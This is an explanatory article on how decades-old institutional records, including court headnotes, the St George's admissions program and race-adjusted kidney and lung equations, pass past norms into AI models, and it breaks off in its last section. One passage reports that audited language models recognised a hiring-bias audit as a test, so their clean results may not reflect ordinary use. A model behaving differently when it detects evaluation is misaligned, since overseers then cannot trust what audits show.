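# How old institutional records carry past values into AI models

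## How old records become training data

An AI model gets most of its behaviour from examples, whereas an older kind of program followed rules that someone wrote by hand. Many of those examples began as records, which are documents or data entries that a court, hospital, company or university made in the course of its work and kept. People made these records without AI in mind, while deciding whom to admit, how to measure a patient or which word to use for a stranger, and they followed their organisation's norms as they did so. Those norms, stated or not, are the organisation's institutional values.

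When a developer trains a model on decades-old records, the model can absorb norms as well as facts from them. This clearly happens in some cases, but in others the model's output resembles an old norm for some other reason. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how a record gets from a filing cabinet into a model and who makes the choices along the way.

### From a courtroom to a chatbot

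A judge writing an opinion in 1955 chose which facts to recount, whose testimony to believe and what to call the parties. Officials who set the court's retention rules then decided whether the file would survive. In the United States, a commercial publisher has often contributed to the record as well. West Publishing, part of the information company Thomson Reuters, employs editors to write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes the editors' instructions to keep to 800 characters where possible, include only the essential facts, and generally follow the court's language. A judge's wording from 1955 can therefore appear in a summary that lawyers still search today.

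Next, somebody has to pay for digitisation. A library or publisher scans the pages, and optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the images into machine-readable text. Whoever commissions the work picks the volumes and decides how many errors to tolerate. The developer's staff then choose sources for a corpus, a large collection of text or images used for study or training. They are more likely to choose sources that are already digital, clean and legally safe. Engineers then write rules, or train small models, to remove duplicates, garbled scans and text they judge toxic or poor. The 1955 opinion might be removed because the judge quoted a slur, or kept because formal legal prose scores well on a quality filter. If it is kept, its provenance (who made it, when, for what purpose, and who has handled it since) tends to be lost, leaving one string of characters among billions.

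Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over the whole corpus. Nobody at this stage evaluates whether the judgments in an old record were right. Engineers choose how much weight each source gets, but within a source, the procedure rewards accurate prediction of prejudiced sentences as much as any others.

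Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's behaviour through examples and feedback. Staff and contractors write sample answers and compare outputs, following the company's guidelines. They can teach a chatbot not to repeat the judge's language while the associations from pretraining persist, so values inherited from old records are hard to find by examining the finished product.

Many models skip these two stages and learn directly from pairs of questions and answers. The *Ross* case documents one example unusually well. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, wanted a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos for training, each with one legal question and four to six passages graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of West's headnotes to frame the questions.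 The "great" passage was most often the one that West had linked to the headnote for its subscribers' convenience, so West's judgement became the right answer in the training data.

### Four routes from a past norm to a model

The *Ross* memos are an example of the most direct route, in which past decisions become labels. A label is the answer a model learns to give for a training example. Suppose a bank trains a model on thirty years of loan applications, each marked approved or refused. If its loan officers used to turn down women who had taken time off to raise children, the model learns to refuse such applications. The file doesn't record which refusals were prudent and which were prejudiced. Deleting the column for sex may not help much, because a gap in employment can serve as a proxy, a recorded detail that stands in for an unrecorded one.

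Recorded numbers can also reflect past norms. If a school's teachers take ten marks off every late essay, an essay that would have earned 72 appears in the register only as 62. A model that learns to predict ability from those marks will treat punctuality as part of ability, and will underrate pupils whose evening jobs made their work late. This is harder to spot than a biased decision because a mark looks like a plain fact.

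Old records can also pass their categories on to a model. For example, a toy shop might sort its catalogue into "boys" and "girls", and years later a developer might use those categories to train a model that sorts new products. The model has to put a chemistry set in one of the two, and both reflect the shop's old idea of who plays with what. Labelling the examples more carefully would not fix this, because the scheme has no third category.

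The most diffuse route is the language of old text. A model that learns to predict the next word in cookbooks that always call their reader "the housewife" will learn to write "she" after "the cook", even if the books never state that cooking is women's work. *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (Levendowski, 2018) describes a well-known demonstration of this mechanism on more recent text, using word2vec, a toolkit that Google released in 2013. Word2vec represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. A user can therefore solve analogies by arithmetic, for example by subtracting "man" from "computer programmer", adding "woman", and looking for the nearest word. In 2016 researchers at Boston University and Microsoft did this with the version that Google had trained on news articles, and the result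 was "homemaker". Journalists of the 2000s had supplied that association without anyone deciding to teach it, and there is no reason to expect older text to behave differently, except in which associations it supplies.

The right repair depends on the route. The bank can have its old applications decided again. The school can restore the ten marks if someone recorded which essays were late. The shop can draw up a new scheme and relabel everything under it. The cookbook has no single entry to correct.

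### Why old data stays in use

Collecting new records to replace those that carry old norms is often expensive and sometimes impossible. A bank that wants thirty years of repayment histories under fair lending rules, for example, has to wait thirty years. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) add in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* that large datasets may need privileged material that only a few institutions can obtain, such as anonymised medical records or the logs of self-driving cars.

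Habit does the rest, and Koch and colleagues measured it. They studied benchmarks, the shared datasets on which researchers train and compare models, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that links machine-learning papers to the datasets they use. For each research task, such as face recognition or machine translation, they computed a Gini coefficient, the statistic that economists use for inequality of income:

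G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets in use for the task, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average of those counts. A value of 0 means that researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 means that they all use the same one. By 2020 the median value across tasks was 0.60. Koch and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the value had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after adjusting for the size and age of each task.

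In the same study, half of the task communities drew at least 57.8% of their dataset usage from datasets built for a different task. In computer vision, the figure was 71.9%. Most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed but used their own less, so a lack of new data does not explain the borrowing. Across the whole field, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

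A few groups' choices therefore spread norms widely, including into settings those groups did not plan for. However, the figures describe benchmarks only up to about 2020, before the huge text corpora behind today's chatbots became the centre of attention. Language research was also the exception to the pattern, with half of its communities borrowing less than 27.4% of the time and concentration growing more slowly. Koch and colleagues do not call borrowing bad in itself, since shared datasets make results comparable.

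Researchers still reuse existing datasets. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) counts 172 open datasets used in recent papers on educational data, of which 116 (67.4%) came from an earlier publication. An old dataset can also stay public despite warnings about its use. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) gives the example of a set of Boston house prices from 1978, which is still public so that others can check past results and study social bias, although its maintainers discourage any other use.

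### Copyright and "biased, low-friction data"

The third reason is legal, and it is Levendowski's subject. Her claim is that copyright steers developers towards biased material. Most of what people have written or photographed in living memory belongs to somebody. A large company can get round this: Facebook built a collection out of its users' photographs, IBM bought access to medical literature through a partnership with a cancer hospital, and Google negotiated licences with news agencies. A newcomer who wants to build a fairer system can do none of that, and turns to whatever is easy to get and unlikely to provoke a lawsuit. Levendowski calls such material "biased, low-friction data". Her examples include the emails of the failed energy company Enron, books old enough to be out of copyright, and Wikipedia, whose free licence makes it safe to copy and whose editors, by a 2011 survey, were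 only 8.5% women. (She notes that other researchers put the share at about 16%.)

Levendowski's remedy is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. She argues that training has a new and "highly transformative" purpose because it turns works into data, and that a developer copies even a novel for the facts it contains about how people use language. She notes that courts have accepted the copying of whole works before, as when Google scanned millions of books for its search engine, and she argues that training does not harm the market for the originals. If she is right, a developer can legally add modern copyrighted works to reduce the share of biased material in a dataset, or choose works that fill a particular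 gap.

Michael Carroll, reviewing the article for the legal journal Jotwell in 2019, found it persuasive on the whole but a little underdeveloped. He thought Levendowski's reading of the second fair use factor counts the new purpose twice, when that factor normally concerns how much creative expression the original contains. He also wanted to know how much training data an outside investigator could publish under fair use. Levendowski acknowledges this difficulty. Courts have been more favorable to copying that the public never sees, which gives companies a reason to keep their training data closed, while anyone who wants to audit the data needs it to be open.

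Her main example, word2vec, raises a further doubt, because it was biased even though the articles it was trained on were modern, copyrighted and licensed. She concedes that copyrighted works are not neutral. Fair use gives developers more material to choose from, but reducing bias still depends on which material they choose.

American courts have since ruled on training, with mixed results for her remedy. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California sided with developers on the training itself in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both suits over copyrighted books. As EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out, each judge ruled on the facts of his own case, and the *Bartz* judge treated Anthropic's library of pirated copies as a separate matter. The rulings give some support to the view that training is a new purpose. They also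 suggest that Levendowski overestimated how much legal risk would deter the largest companies, which copied the books anyway. Her account probably fits cautious developers better, such as universities and small firms.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit went the other way in *Ross*, holding on September 29, 2026 that ROSS had infringed copyright in West's headnotes. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision, which covers 2,243 headnotes, as the first US appellate ruling on whether training can be fair use. ROSS's hope of competing directly with West's research service counted against it, as did its use of the headnotes for a very similar purpose. ROSS's system only retrieved existing passages and generated no text, so the decision does not settle the suits over chatbots. Kevin Madigan, writing for the rights holders' group Copyright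 Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), nonetheless reads it as a warning to chatbot makers. Dave Hansen, in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the judges did fair use a disservice. In November, Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) still reported that American courts had not settled the matter.

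None of these cases was about bias, so no judge has yet weighed Levendowski's argument that correcting a dataset is a reason to allow copying. But *Ross* weakens her remedy, because she wanted newcomers to be able to challenge incumbents, and ROSS was a newcomer that trained on an incumbent's material. Thomson Reuters may go on training its own search tools on the headnotes, while everyone else can still use the underlying opinions, including those from 1955, because opinions carry no copyright.

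### A three-part test

That a norm could have entered a model by one of the four routes does not establish that it did. Three things would have to hold:

1. The norm is in the records.
2. The model reproduces it.
3. Changing the records changes the model.

In the bank example, an investigator checks the first by comparing the loan officers' decisions on applicants who were alike except for a gap in employment. For the second, she gives the model matched applications. For the third, she corrects the labels, retrains the model with everything else unchanged, and checks whether the difference shrinks. Without this last step, she has only a similarity between the officers' decisions and the model's, and a plausible explanation for it. The model might have learned the pattern from other data or from the people who did the post-training.

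The third part is the hardest to meet, partly because it requires the records themselves. Google published the word2vec toolkit but not the news corpus. The researchers who had found the bias wrote, in a passage Levendowski quotes, that this made it "impracticable and even impossible" to reduce the stereotypes during training. Most universities also cannot afford to pretrain a large model even once, and a proper comparison needs at least two runs, preferably more, because results vary somewhat by chance.

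Even an investigator with the corpus and the money to run the experiment would have trouble interpreting the result. The norms in a 1955 court opinion also appear in newspapers, novels and later opinions that quote it, so the model may behave just as before when the opinion is removed, even if the opinion had contributed. If she removes everything that might carry the norm, she also removes much vocabulary and historical fact, and that loss could instead explain a change in the model's answers. These problems are manageable with a small labelled dataset like the bank's, and the whole experiment might take an afternoon. For a chatbot, usually only the developer can attempt it, and most outside evidence goes no further than the second part.

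## A medical school's admissions program that copied its past decisions

In the early 1980s, about 2,000 people a year applied for the 150 places at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Staff interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those, so the school rejected most applicants on paper. From 1982 a computer program did all of this initial screening. Its author had tuned it to agree with the school's earlier human selectors, and it marked down women and applicants with non-European names. The case is an early example of past decisions serving as labels, although a person rather than a training procedure worked out the pattern.

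### How the program worked

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the application forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped that a program would treat applicants more consistently than a group of readers did. He studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate them, and adjusted the rules until the results matched. In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports a 90–95% correlation between the two sets of grades. The school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors.

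The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth and entered each applicant into the program as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law, later found that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added 3 on average. A higher score made rejection more likely. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, recalls in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that he watched one application score 19 as a white man's, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman's, which meant a rejection. The 18-point difference is the sum of the commission's two figures.

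Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. In *Figure it out*, a Times Higher Education article, Younge (1995) gives the same number for non-Caucasian applicants alone, in a single year. At the school's usual rate of offers per interview, 60 more interviews would have led to about 42 offers.

Sixty applicants are only 3% of 2,000. If the program and the panel disagreed about 5–10% of applicants, they disagreed about 100 to 200 people a year. A program without the two penalties would probably have matched the panel only a few percentage points less often. No one could therefore have detected the discrimination from the agreement rate in the 1979 trial, and that rate is weak evidence that the panel had discriminated to exactly the same degree.

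### How staff exposed it

William Evans, a junior administrator who operated the program, raised concerns about it in 1984. According to an internal memo that Collier quotes, Evans's manager told him to keep the matter confidential "lest Dr Collier should hear of it", because Collier was known for his work on discrimination. IEEE Spectrum reports that other staff reviewed the program and noticed that it weighted names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

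The student body gave outsiders little reason for suspicion. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge attributes this to clearing, the late round in which universities fill leftover places once exam results are known. Of the non-Caucasian students, 37% had got in this way on their grades, compared with 11% of Caucasian students.

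In November 1986 Collier walked past an open office door and saw Evans entering applications. He asked Evans to change one applicant's sex and ethnicity, and watched the score go from 19 to 37. Franglen happened to come in. Collier told him that the program was illegal, and Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, with whom he had recently published an article accusing other London medical schools of discrimination, wrote to the commission. Many colleagues then shunned Collier, and he was told that he had forfeited any chance of becoming a professor. (He did become one several years later, and eventually received a public apology.)

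The commission found in February 1988 that the school had broken the law, but decided against serving a non-discrimination notice, the formal sanction available to it. St George's scrapped the program, tried to contact people it might have harmed, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. Three is very few if the program denied interviews to up to 60 people a year for about four years.

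The commission also recommended that selectors receive training and find out what any program they used contained, and that no one person have sole charge of a stage of selection. It asked for a question about racial origin on the national form, because nobody could tell whether a school was rejecting minority applicants unfairly without knowing how many had applied. The national admissions body began collecting this information in autumn 1989.

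### What deleting a field achieves

Keeping race out of the program often fails to prevent racial discrimination, so there is reason to collect more data about race. An invented example shows why leaving race out can fail.

Suppose a college has records of 1,000 past applicants, all with the same grades. Its panel interviewed 480 of the 800 white applicants (60%) and 60 of the 200 from ethnic minorities (30%). The college fits a model that estimates how likely the panel would have been to interview someone, and invites everyone who scores above 50%. If two new applicants have those same grades, and Ann is white and Ravi is Asian, the model gives Ann 60% and Ravi 30%, so only Ann gets an interview.

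The college now deletes the ethnic-origin field and refits the model, but surnames are still on the form. Among the past applicants, 180 of the 200 from minorities had a non-European surname, and so did 20 of the 800 white applicants. The panel had interviewed 54 of the 180 and 12 of the 20, or 66 of the 200 applicants with non-European surnames, so Ravi's surname gives him a score of 33%. Ann's surname puts her with the other 800 applicants, of whom the panel interviewed 474, so she scores 59.25%.

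As long as the panel's decisions depended only on ethnic group, the gap that survives is

surviving gap = original gap × (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ is the minority share among people with non-European surnames and p₀ is the minority share among everyone else. Here that is 30 × (0.90 − 0.025) = 26.25 percentage points, so deleting the field has removed only an eighth of the gap. If the college deletes surnames too, birthplace can take over as the proxy. Suppose that 100 of the minority applicants and 40 of the white ones were born abroad, as Ravi was and Ann was not:

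| Information used besides grades | Ann | Ravi | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Surname | 59.25% | 33% | 26.25 |
| Birthplace | 56.5% | 38.6% | 17.9 |
| None | 54% | 54% | 0 |

Ravi gets an interview only in the last row. The model also starts to penalise white applicants who have foreign surnames or were born abroad, although the panel never did. Real application forms contain many more clues, such as schools, languages and hobbies, and a model can combine them.

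The human selectors may themselves have been going by surname. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990. Among the British nationals, a non-European surname lowered the odds of acceptance by a factor of 1.68, after adjusting for grades and other predictors. After accounting for surname, the researchers found that ethnic origin made no further difference. A model fitted to decisions like these would predict just as well without the ethnic-origin field, because the surname would already contain the useful information. McManus and colleagues recommended anonymous application forms.

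### Amazon's résumés and today's language models

Franglen chose his proxies deliberately, but Amazon's engineers seem to have ended up with theirs by accident, according to Dastin (2018). The Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relies on five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014 a team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to score candidates from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and recognised some 50,000 terms. By 2015 the company had realised that the system penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

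Engineers made the programs neutral to those terms, but could not be sure that other terms would not have the same effect. One of Dastin's sources said that the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

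The story is weaker evidence of inherited values than its fame suggests. Amazon published no data, and Dastin does not say what the models learned to predict. They may have copied the recruiters' preferences if they learned whom Amazon had hired. But if they learned only what past applicants were like, the shortage of women among those applicants could have produced the same result even if the recruiters were fair.

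The question also applies to language models, which can judge résumés without being trained on an employer's own hiring records. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real American job postings, they wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates. The two candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time, and it answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screening.

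The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it favoured the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. A field experiment with real applications to 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points, also in favour of White names. But of the thirteen models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women.

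They suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced patterns from its pretraining data and that developers later reversed those patterns through post-training. This is plausible, but the audit establishes only how the models behave. They did not compare any model before and after post-training, and only one model in the panel dates from 2023.

For *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference after correction for multiple testing. Being listed first in a ranking helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect they measured, or more. When given identical applications side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked about the exercise, the models usually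 identified it as a fairness or bias test. A clean result on an obvious test may therefore be weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

Names are also only one kind of clue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work on nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in which the prose of résumés still revealed candidates' demographic identity after identifying details were removed. This is the same problem Ravi had, but with thousands of possible proxies instead of two.

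### The defence that nothing had changed

Lowry and Macpherson thought it important that Franglen's program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". They meant this as a criticism of the whole profession, but it can also serve as a defence, because if the selectors would have rejected the same people anyway, the program made nobody worse off. The school instead said that it had no idea the program took race into account, and that nobody had raised this when the program was reviewed. This is hard to reconcile with IEEE Spectrum's account of the internal review.

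The first defence has some force as a claim about numbers, but it fails as a claim about responsibility because the selectors' practice was already unlawful and copying it did not make it lawful. It also overlooks that a single rule can apply some selectors' bias to every affected applicant. Suppose that two of a school's six selectors mark down applicants with foreign names. If each form goes to one selector at random, such an applicant has a two-in-three chance of a fair reading. A program tuned to the panel's average takes some points off every one of them.

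Human selectors can also change. McManus and colleagues found that white applicants' odds of acceptance at British medical schools were 2.7 times those of comparable applicants from ethnic minorities in their 1986 cohort, and 1.46 times in the 1991 one. The scandal at St George's may have contributed to the improvement. A program that kept to the habits of 1979 would have missed it. Still, a programmer can delete a 15-point penalty in minutes, and Franglen's remark that it used to be worse may mean that somebody had already reduced it, so IEEE Spectrum goes a little too far in arguing that he had ensured the panel's biases would be "replayed in perpetuity". But few people were checking the program. The commission criticised staff because many did not know what it contained and those who did failed to report the bias.

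Once somebody looked, however, the discrimination at St George's was unusually easy to prove because the penalty was written into the program. Evans needed only to change two entries for a single applicant. The old panel could not have reread the same form without remembering the name on it. To detect discrimination by human selectors, McManus and colleagues needed thousands of applicants and a statistical model that began with thirty variables. They found a significant disadvantage for non-European surnames at 12 of the 28 schools, and still had to consider whether white applicants had seemed stronger on non-academic grounds.

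Language models fall in between. An auditor can run a test like Collier's thousands of times, changing the name on an application and asking again. But the model has no written rule like the 15-point one for the auditor to read, and GPT-3.5-turbo's preference showed up only across many pairs. One rejected applicant who tried Collier's test on that model would most likely have got the same answer both times.

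## Race adjustments stored in medical records

Franglen's program added its penalty while scoring an application, so Evans could expose it by changing two entries. In American medicine, the adjustment for race usually came earlier, when a laboratory applied it to a test result and the adjusted figure went into the patient's file. To a developer who trains a model on that file, the figure looks like an ordinary measurement. Doctors relied on such adjustments particularly for kidney and lung tests.

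### One blood test, three results

Kidneys filter waste from the blood, and the glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume they filter per minute. Measuring it directly means tracking how fast the body clears a marker substance. Laboratories usually estimate it instead, using creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The estimate (eGFR) is in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size. A value below 60 can lead to a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, and at 20 or below an American adult can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant.

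The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group, published the equation that most American laboratories were using by 2021. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, a page from the US government's kidney institute, gives this 2009 equation as:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if African American]

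Scr is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. "Min" takes the smaller of the two values in its brackets and "max" the larger, so only one of the creatinine terms matters for any given patient. The replacement, in the National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)*, has no term for race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

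Here α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. Take a woman of 55 with a creatinine of 2.8, which is four times κ:

| Equation | Calculation | eGFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, file says Black | 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^55 × 1.018 × 1.159 | 21.2 |
| 2009, file says anything else | 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.993^55 × 1.018 | 18.3 |
| 2021 | 142 × 4^−1.200 × 0.9938^55 × 1.012 | 19.3 |

Under the old equation, this woman could start her wait for a kidney if she was white but not if she was Black. A Black woman of her age needed a creatinine of about 2.9 to reach the threshold, and a white woman about 2.6. Under the new equation, both need about 2.7.

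The 1.159 multiplier came from a statistical fit to 8,254 research participants, 31.5% of them Black. At the same measured GFR, the Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average. A common explanation was that Black people have more muscle, an assertion Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) call false in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*. The multiplier described a real average in that sample, but treating race as a biological fact with two possible values was a normative choice. As a result, a patient with one Black parent got either the full 15.9% adjustment or none.

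### Did removing race make the estimates better?

CKD-EPI tested the equations on 4,050 other people whose GFR doctors had measured directly. These are the median errors:

| Equation | Black participants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 without the 1.159 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

These figures give some support to the defenders of the coefficient. The 2021 equation is about as far off for Black patients as the old one, in the other direction, and further off for everyone else. The difference between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. In a 2020 commentary quoted by MDedge, the nephrologist Andrew Levey and his coauthors asked for "a more cautious approach" that would keep the estimates accurate and avoid disadvantaging any racial group. Simply deleting the coefficient would also have led to some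 unnecessary diagnoses. It would have raised the share of Black American adults with an eGFR below 60 from 5.8% to 10.4%, or 981,038 more people, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*.

Supporters of removing the race adjustment answered that race is a social category and a poor guide to anyone's biology. They could also argue that overestimating kidney function does more harm than underestimating it, because an overestimate can delay specialist care or a transplant, while an underestimate tends to bring attention sooner. Black Americans already have disproportionately high rates of kidney failure. The argument is good for transplants but weaker for drug doses, where an error in either direction can hurt the patient.

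Better measurement could settle much of the dispute. Race-free equations that combine creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, are more accurate and have smaller differences between racial groups. NIDDK's *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy* describes the bias in the 2021 creatinine equation as small and acceptable for routine decisions, and notes that adding cystatin C reduces it.

### The lungs of slaves and soldiers

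The race adjustment for lung tests is older and has a worse history. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and how fast. In the 1850s Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician who defended slavery, used one on enslaved people, reported that their lung capacity was about 20% lower than white people's, and cited this as a reason to keep them at forced labour. After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould published measurements of Union soldiers that also showed lower capacity in Black soldiers. Clinicians have used race to interpret lung tests ever since, as *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* recounts.

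Doctors compare a patient's lung test result with the value they would expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For a long time they also matched for race. Suppose the race-specific equation predicts 3.5 litres for a Black man and a race-neutral one predicts 3.9. If he exhales 3.0 litres, his result is 86% of the expected value under the first equation and 77% under the second. Doctors usually treat 80% to 120% as normal, so his result counts as abnormal only under the race-neutral equation.

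American and European lung societies rejected fixed race adjustments in 2021. Race-neutral equations followed in 2022, and the American Thoracic Society recommended them in 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that the new equation is a weighted average of the old race-specific ones, and is race-neutral only in that the choice of equation no longer depends on race.

Projections from a national health survey suggest that the switch to race-neutral results could change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. Findings of impairment without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments would go up by about $1.1 billion for Black veterans and down by about $0.5 billion for white veterans. But a diagnosis can also keep someone from getting a job or an operation. Under the switch,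 754,000 Black adults could fail the lung standard for firefighters, though most of them have presumably never applied. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were also less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients.

The old and new equations predict symptoms, hospital admissions and deaths about equally well. They rank patients in much the same order and differ mainly in who falls below a cutoff. Defenders of the adjustment point out that healthy Black volunteers exhale less air on average. But if some of the "healthy" volunteers had lungs already damaged by bad air or poverty, the adjustment treated that damage as normal. Nobody yet knows how many of the new findings are disease that doctors used to miss and how many are false alarms.

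### What a model would learn from the files

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its files from 2010 to 2020 to decide which patients should see a kidney specialist. The label is whether a doctor referred the patient, and the doctors referred people whose eGFR was below 30. A Black patient whose eGFR would have been 27 without the race coefficient had 31 in her file, and nobody referred her. The model learns that patients like her don't need a specialist. If the hospital tests it on other files from the same years, it will look accurate, because doctors based those referrals on eGFRs with the same adjustment.

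Deleting the race column does little to hide race from a model. Anyone with a patient's creatinine, age and sex can calculate the 2009 eGFR without the race coefficient and divide the recorded value by the result. The ratio is close to 1.159 for Black patients and close to 1 for everyone else, so a model can learn to infer race from the recorded eGFR and those three values.

The hospital could instead recalculate every eGFR with the 2021 equation, but this would not change the past referrals. In the corrected files, many Black patients with an eGFR of 28 did not see a specialist, while white patients with the same value did. If the model can infer race from anything else in the file, it will learn to refer Black patients later, which reproduces something like the old coefficient. To prevent this, the hospital has to ask doctors to review the old cases or choose a label that the equation did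 not affect, such as whether the patient later needed dialysis. With a label like dialysis, a model that has information about race might even learn to correct for the adjustment.

Records that span the change in equations can also show a change in eGFR when the patient's kidneys haven't changed. The 55-year-old woman's eGFR would have dropped from 21 to 19 if she was Black and risen from 18 to 19 if she was white. For this reason, NIDDK advises doctors to judge trends using a single equation. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly, so a developer can't assume one date for the switch. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation and its partners were still urging hospitals and drug makers to stop using outdated equations to set doses.

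Text filters can't catch these adjustments, because "eGFR 21" contains no objectionable word and is a plausible value. To spot the adjustment, someone would need to know the patient's race, her creatinine level and which equation was used, and many records don't name the equation.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The hospital above is invented, but in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of fault in a commercial product that health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. Unlike most outside investigators, the researchers had the algorithm's predictions, the data behind them, the quantity it predicted, and records of what happened to the patients.

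The data covered 100,009 patient-years. Each patient received a risk score, and the health system automatically selected anyone in the 97th percentile or above. Doctors helped decide whether to select patients between the 55th and 96th percentiles. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

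The problem came from the label the algorithm was trained to predict, which was how much a patient would cost, used as a proxy for how ill the patient would be. For example, two people may have equally bad diabetes. One lives near a clinic, sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, misses most appointments and costs $7,000. A model trained on the bills can predict both costs accurately and still wrongly rank the first patient as needier. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm scored them as healthier than they were.

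Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Nobody set this norm or wrote it as a coefficient. No accountant decided that Black patients should receive less, and every bill may have been correct. The evidence is also much stronger than in the Amazon story, because the researchers knew what the algorithm had learned to predict and could compare it with the patients' actual health.

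### Chatbots and the old equations

Language models can pick up the same adjustments from textbooks and websites. Between May and August 2023, Omiye and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Two physicians checked every answer for discredited claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

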